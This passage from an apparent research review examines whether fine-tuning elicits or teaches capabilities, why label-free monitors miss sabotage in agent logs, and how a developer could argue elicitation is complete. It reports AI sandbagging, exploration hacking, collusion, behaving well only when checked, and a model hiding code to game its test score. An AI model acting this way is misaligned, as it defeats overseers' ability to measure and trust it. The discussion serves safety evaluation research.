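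Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller change in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters of a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion, and it reached 91% on GSM8K. Those 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. Nobody could explain school mathematics in that space, so most of the ability must have been in the model before this training.

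But the same paper shows that the number of parameters that must be trained depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. This may be because a model imitating a full solution has to copy its wording and style as well as its reasoning, while a reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. Someone who tried only supervised fine-tuning would have greatly overestimated how much the model needed to change.

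*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) used a less extreme restriction. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. With rank 1, the correction is the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

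Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was trained on 1,000 reasoning traces (worked solutions with all the intermediate thinking) written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. Scores are percentages, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, without figures | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 0.73 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 0.86 |
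| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 0.90 |

The LoRA had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model, but that could still be nearly 10 million, which could hold far more information than the 13 parameters in the other study. This result alone therefore doesn't rule out teaching. Full fine-tuning also used only the 1,000 traces, and Ward and colleagues think models trained on larger datasets probably learn things theirs did not. The study covers one model and mostly mathematical reasoning.

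Parameter counts have another weakness as a test. According to Donoway and colleagues, small adapters such as LoRAs fall clearly behind full fine-tuning once the excess passes a certain number of bits per trained parameter. The threshold is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. Giving the model the skill beforehand lowered the threshold by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. By these figures, the 8-bit run would need roughly 80 to 800 parameters to keep up with full fine-tuning, and the 400-bit run no more than about 400. These ranges overlap even though one run absorbed 50 times as much information as the other, so a small parameter count is less informative than a small number of bits.

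### Training on very few examples

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reduced the number of examples instead. Fine-tuning on 29 DeepSeek-R1 traces recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved only slightly or got worse.

The paper suggests that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. Alternatively, larger models might learn more because they have more parameters to train. To test this, the researchers also trained 32-billion-parameter models with a rank-1 LoRA, and the gains were still substantial. This makes training capacity an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that larger models learn something new more quickly from a few examples.

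The 29 examples may not be a small amount of information either. Ward and colleagues' 1,000 traces contained roughly 10 million tokens, so 29 traces of similar length would contain about 290,000. An average excess of 0.1 bits per token would then add up to 29,000 bits, far more than the 400 in the yes-or-no example, although much of that information could be about style.

The smaller models also show a problem with any measure based on loss. Their validation loss improved, so they predicted R1's traces better, but they hardly got better at solving problems. They may have learned to write like R1 without being able to reason like it. Excess description length could count this imitation as absorbed information, so an experimenter should always report the measure next to the task score.

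### Two thousand labels or thirty thousand

The effect of training-set size may also help distinguish teaching from elicitation. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, golden-label training gained about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing. They think larger training runs probably teach the model something new as well as eliciting what it already has.

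This is plausible, since golden labels, unlike a model's own, add outside information. It is probably most convincing for Alpaca, where the labels record which replies people preferred. Thousands of these labels could teach a model those particular people's tastes, which it could not have learned beforehand. GSM8K labels don't add this kind of information, because whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

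But the contrast could arise without any teaching. Suppose a model can already judge solutions with 90% accuracy, but 2,000 golden labels bring out only 80%. Another 28,000 could elicit the rest. If the model's own labels are 75% accurate, adding more of them might not help, because the model would keep training on the same kinds of mistakes. The unsupervised methods would then level off because of their poor labels, and the later gain from golden labels would still be elicitation. The runs that collapsed to 50–55% are even weaker evidence, since something clearly went wrong in the training. Shrivastava and colleagues also did not test ICM on the larger sets.

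Two further experiments would help decide between these explanations. The first is to add mistakes to the 30,000 golden labels, ideally of similar kinds to the model's own, until they are as inaccurate as the model's labels. If training on these labels no longer improves the model, bad labels are enough to explain why the unsupervised methods levelled off.

The other is to measure how much information each part of the gain required. Suppose the loss on golden labels drops from 1 bit to 0.6 after the first 100 labels, stays there until label 2,000, and then falls steadily to 0.4 by label 30,000. The excess is 40 bits after 2,000 labels and 3,240 bits after 30,000. The early improvement is twice as large as the later one but requires a small fraction of the information. This would suggest that the first 2,000 labels mostly elicit and the rest mostly teach, although a slow training procedure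 could produce a similar curve.

### Choosing a threshold, a procedure and the labels

No agreed number of bits separates elicitation from teaching. Donoway and colleagues found different thresholds per parameter in their experiments, but leave open what explains them and what the exact values should be. An experimenter can get reference points by running the same task on a model that certainly has the capability, such as a password-locked one, and on a similar model that lacks it. Planted capabilities may be unusually easy to recover, so the reference point from a password-locked model could be too low.

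The result also depends on the training procedure. With a much lower learning rate, the sudden drop in the first example might come after 100 labels instead of 10, which would raise the excess from 8 bits to 80. Similarly, if the model updates only after every 64 labels, the first 64 count for 1 bit each, and the excess can't be lower than about 51 bits. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same procedure. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning and have not yet extended it to reinforcement learning, so it can't settle the dispute about what reward training adds.

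Very small values are hard to measure. If the final model assigns 97% probability to its top answer and is right 97% of the time, chance will typically move the summed loss over 1,000 labels by about 27 bits in either direction. An excess of 400 bits would be easy to detect, but one of 8 bits would not. A large test set and repeated runs on different samples of the data reduce this uncertainty.

The excess can be small even when the model lacked something it needed. In the poem experiment, the model would have had to learn the preference for poems about the sun from golden labels, but a few examples would probably have been enough, so the excess would be small. Simple facts take few bits to convey, so the measure can't distinguish teaching the model such a fact from eliciting a latent skill.

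Both parts of the formula need trusted labels. If an experimenter uses the model's own labels, a small excess shows only that those labels were easy for the model to predict, and the model may predict its consistent mistakes as easily as the truth.

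## Extending the result to tasks nobody can check

Relying on a method where no answer key exists requires the premise introduced earlier, that the untested task resembles the tested one in whatever makes the method work. Tasks in the same subject can still differ in this respect. For example, a method might identify correct solutions in school mathematics only because nothing else about the solutions stands out to the model, then fail on harder mathematics where writing style also stands out.

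To judge whether an uncheckable task resembles the tasks a method was tested on, a user has to know what makes the method work. Results so far suggest that label-free methods such as ICM and bootstrapping work when the model already has the concept that the labels should express, no other feature of the examples is more prominent, true and false examples are about equally common, and every example has a definite answer. The usual GSM8K training sets meet all four conditions, but someone searching an AI agent's actions for sabotage can't count on any of them.

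### Reasons to expect methods to carry over

Cotra accepts the premise when the step is small because the technique never depended on expert knowledge. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, she concludes that researchers might be able to do most of the development while experts can still grade the results.

Cotra also asks researchers to show that the human work wouldn't have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times as long. An experimenter could look for a similar trend in tasks with known answers. If the share of the gap recovered falls steadily as tasks get harder, that is a warning, even if it is still high on the hardest task.

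For models that outperform every expert, Cotra proposed the three checks mentioned earlier. Each replaces the missing answer key with an assumption:

| Check | Assumption | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a model trained by experts with one trained by ordinary people, giving both groups AI assistance | Good assistance makes up for missing expertise | Both groups miss the same thing |
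| Compare a model trained on people's judgements with one trained on what later happened | Good decisions lead to good outcomes that people can observe | Luck, or tampering with the records |
| Inspect the model with tools that have already helped people play better Go | The tools also work on other models and subjects | The model relies on concepts the tools can't detect |

### Objections to the argument

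Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned in comments on a draft of Cotra's post that a technique might work in an experiment only because of conditions that later disappear. For example, the AI might be too limited to model human psychology in detail, or the experiment might apply only a little optimisation. The test questions might also resemble the training questions, whereas a very capable system would change its own surroundings. He wanted researchers to list the conditions in their experiment that might be necessary for its success.

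The amount of optimisation is one example of why such a list is useful. A program that picks the most convincing of four answers may well pick the best one. If it picks from a million, even with the same model, questions and reader, it is much more likely to choose an answer that is wrong in a way the reader can't see.

Yudkowsky also preferred finding the knowledge inside the model to shaping its behaviour from outside. Cotra replied that there was room for both. She had emphasised training by less able people because the problem is concrete and progress on it is easy to recognise. She doubted that neuroscience-like tools would still help when people don't understand the concepts a model uses.

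Hubinger expected that making a model useful at a task would mostly require engineering specific to that task. If so, success would be weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere. He suggested working directly on making models answer honestly. Cotra answered that researchers should skip the product engineering, and that a focus on honesty might lead them to correct mistakes people can already spot. Hubinger found the point about honesty persuasive but still worried about wasted engineering.

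A model that behaves well only while people can check its work would be a more serious problem. The method could then pass a test whose answers people can check and still fail on the real task. A test would be informative only if the model couldn't tell which tasks people can check. Cotra concedes that her proposed projects are not designed to expose such behaviour, but she expects milder forms to appear first, when researchers can still study them.

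### Features more salient than the truth

Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on datasets that lack some of the usual favourable conditions but still have answers for scoring. They used Llama 3.1 base models, which judged each statement without reasoning first. The methods included bootstrapped prompts, CCS probes and probes based on principal component analysis (PCA). The researchers recorded the model's activations for each statement twice, once with a positive answer attached and once with a negative one. PCA finds the direction along which the differences between these paired activations vary most across statements.

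They also tested training on easy questions with known answers, known as easy-to-hard generalization. Their easy questions compared the sizes of numbers.

One dataset contained pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with that solution's answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Altering punctuation, such as by adding exclamation marks, usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion was more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

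Naturally occurring features caused similar trouble. LIAR is a set of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. On Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the task was to identify sexually explicit comments. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

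The poem test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* used a preference the model had no way to learn. Here, the prompt named the concept, but the methods still tended to find a different one.

### Training data with few bad examples

Sabotage is rare, so most examples in a realistic training set would be harmless. In theory, this should ruin CCS and PCA probes because of how researchers prepare the activations. To remove the effect of the added word, they subtract the average activation of the "true" versions from each "true" version, and do the same for the "false" versions. If every statement in the training set is correct, all the "true" versions are right and all the "false" versions are wrong, so subtracting the averages should also remove the difference between right and wrong.

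On GSM8K, CCS and PCA probes did significantly worse than with balanced data when all the training solutions were correct, but about as well or better when all the solutions were incorrect. The argument above implies that they should do worse in both cases, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The results were worse on Ctrl-Z, a set of ten-step command sequences written by AI agents. Some of the sequences download and run a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. It had trained only on number comparisons, so the shortage of malicious sequences couldn't affect it. But with the 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

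Even 0.87 may be too low to find rare sabotage. It roughly corresponds to catching 80% of malicious sequences while wrongly flagging 20% of safe ones. If 100 of 10,000 sequences were malicious, the probe would catch 80 of them and raise 1,980 false alarms.

Performance on Ctrl-Z was already poor with balanced data, so imbalance was only part of the problem. In a summary of their work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues blame salient features such as answer length. A method could also score above chance by recognising a weaker model's style, because that model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. Even the better scores therefore need careful interpretation.

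### Questions with no determinate answer

Some real questions will be too hard or too vague for the model to answer, and a good method should give them intermediate scores. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with claims about what political policies ought to be, which have no objectively correct answer. They measured a method's relative confidence on mathematics as

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

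where G is the set of truth scores for the mathematics solutions, P is the set for the political claims, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. Suppose the mathematics scores are widely spread, with a variance of 4, while the political scores cluster around the same average with a variance of 0.2. Relative confidence is then about 0.95. If both sets have the same average and variance, it is 0.5. If the political scores cluster 6 points below the mathematics average, it falls to about 0.18.

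Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6. CCS learned to separate mathematics from politics, and bootstrapped prompting classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, and the obvious difference between the two kinds of question probably made CCS more likely to fail. The bootstrapping result is more worrying, because a user who kept only the confident answers would have kept many political opinions along with the mathematics.

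### Why ensembles and easy labels helped only in part

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least one would follow the truth. In one version, a program added the probes one at a time and reversed the vote of any probe that disagreed with the existing ensemble on at least half the examples. This keeps the probes from cancelling each other out, but if most of them follow political leaning, the ensemble probably will too.

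Another version gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy number comparisons. Its formula gives a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those comparisons about 55 times the weight of a probe at 0.5. If one probe out of 128 scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.5, the good probe would have about 30% of the total weight, so the others combined could still override it.

The researchers also trained a single probe using the CCS objective on the hard questions and correct labels on the easy ones. The labels can help exclude a feature that conflicts with the truth on the easy questions, but not a feature that is absent from them. For example, number comparisons have no political leaning, so a probe that responds to both truth and political leaning could get all of them right and still misjudge politicians' statements.

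This probably explains some of the mixed results. Ensembles of PCA probes did not track political leaning on LIAR, but they had no comparable success on Civil Comments. No method did well on all three challenges.

The tests did not include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and they used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM. Methods that let the model reason before answering might also do better. Anyone relying on such a method should test it on data with the same difficulties, because a method could do well on ordinary GSM8K and still fail in these ways.

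### Arguing that elicitation was complete

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out how a developer could argue that a model can't do much better than it did in a safety test. The developer first lists plausible reasons for underperformance. The model might be sandbagging, reluctant to do something harmful, or imitating a human when another approach would work better.

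The argument for prompting uses a helpful-only model, which developers have trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests:

1. The list covers the plausible reasons for underperformance.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of them. For example, if the training includes some dangerous tasks, it should remove reluctance to do harm.
3. Any remaining underperformance, such as sandbagging on a few important tests, is unlikely.

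The argument for fine-tuning tries to remove sandbagging instead of assuming that it is absent:

1. If the model would underperform on the test, it would also underperform on the training examples.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises, and the improvement carries over to the test.

For prompting, the weakest assumption is that the model won't deliberately underperform, or sandbag. A developer could support it by showing that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. Redwood Research judged that models at the time weren't capable of targeted sandbagging, but that may no longer be true. In METR's 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code to extract information about the tests and raise its score. A model that can do this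 might also be able to find ways to lower its score.

The other evidence has limits too. A suspicious drop in performance is hard to notice when nobody knows how well the model should do. Repeated prompting may also fail to elicit a capability that fine-tuning would recover, as Hofstätter and colleagues found with models built to hide an ability.

To keep a capability hidden despite fine-tuning, a model has to underperform in training as well as in the test. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of them, such as colluding with another AI, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and training never corrects the sandbagging. A model that recognises its own writing could also imitate human demonstrations well during training, then underperform when it continues its own text. Redwood Research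 suggests mixing human-written passages into the model's text at irregular points so that the model can't predict which kind comes next.

The need for a reliable training signal is an even bigger problem without a trusted evaluator. Graders can't penalise underperformance they can't recognise, and human demonstrations may teach a worse strategy than the model could find on its own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants, so training them to work like humans could have made them worse. The fine-tuning argument is therefore much stronger for a tester with an answer key than for an overseer without one.

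Even a reliable training signal may not remove all underperformance, because there may be too few examples or the model may sandbag too rarely to affect the training loss much. In reinforcement learning, the model could also avoid trying successful strategies so that training never rewards them, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood Research suggests telling the model which strategies to try and checking that it follows them competently. That check again requires a person or another model that can judge the attempt.

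Experiments on models built to underperform can test parts of both arguments. But researchers can confirm that they have recovered a hidden capability only if they have already observed it, so these experiments can't rule out a capability that nobody has elicited.

A comment on the forum post *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* says that strict guarantees against future elicitation are unachievable, but probabilistic forecasts may be possible. A developer could, for example, act when the upper end of a forecast's 95% range crosses a danger threshold. The forecast still needs trustworthy scores, so it can't show that a capability has been fully elicited on a task nobody can check.

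### Proofs that a computer can check

Research mathematics is a partial exception to the problem of having no trusted evaluator. Experts may need a long time to check an ordinary written proof, but Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, lets a computer check each step. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems.

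Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results had been published without full verification.

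In an elicitation experiment, Lean could replace a human evaluator. Researchers could give a model a set of formally stated problems, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an elicitation method, and count how many proofs Lean accepted. If both runs had the same computing budget, a higher count with the elicitation method would be good evidence of improvement, even if no human could follow the proofs. Researchers would still have to test whether the method elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

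OpenAI's release doesn't provide such a comparison. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't reproduce the elicitation method. The release also can't show that elicitation was complete. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but OpenAI made exceptions for some, including a result on the Riemann zeta function. A different procedure might have solved more of the other problems.

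Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from the formal assumptions. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that the result is new. In 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions in the literature (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

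We also can't infer from the checked proofs how reliable the others are, because results that are easier to formalize may be less likely to contain mistakes. Treating the rest as equally reliable would require another assumption that the two groups are similar. It would be more informative to choose unformalized manuscripts at random, try to formalize them, and record how many contain serious errors.

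### Evidence to assemble before relying on a method

Suppose a company wants to use a label-free method to find sabotage in AI agents' activity logs, including kinds its staff wouldn't recognise. Before relying on the method, the company should assemble:

- A list of the conditions under which the method has worked, with evidence that each holds for the logs. If nobody knows whether a condition holds, the company should treat it as a risk.
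- Test results on several datasets with similar difficulties, such as very few malicious examples, prominent irrelevant features and ambiguous cases. GSM8K alone would have given too favourable a picture of the effect of unbalanced data.
- Results at increasing levels of difficulty, up to the hardest cases that experts can mark.
- A comparison of the method's labels with simple features such as length, topic or which model wrote the commands. A close match would suggest that the method is following the wrong feature, and finding one requires no golden labels.
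- Results on harmless imitations of sabotage that staff have hidden among real logs. If the method misses many of them, the company shouldn't rely on it. If it finds them, it may still miss sabotage that people wouldn't think to imitate.
- Evidence that the model doing the search isn't deliberately underperforming, including tests on models that researchers have trained to hide their abilities.
- Whatever partial checks the task allows, such as automatic tests for contradictions, outcomes that become known later, and expert review of randomly chosen cases the method did not flag.

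If this evidence shows that the method finds more sabotage than an ordinary prompt does, the company can use the method to choose which logs to inspect more closely. The company would need much stronger evidence before treating an unflagged log as safe.
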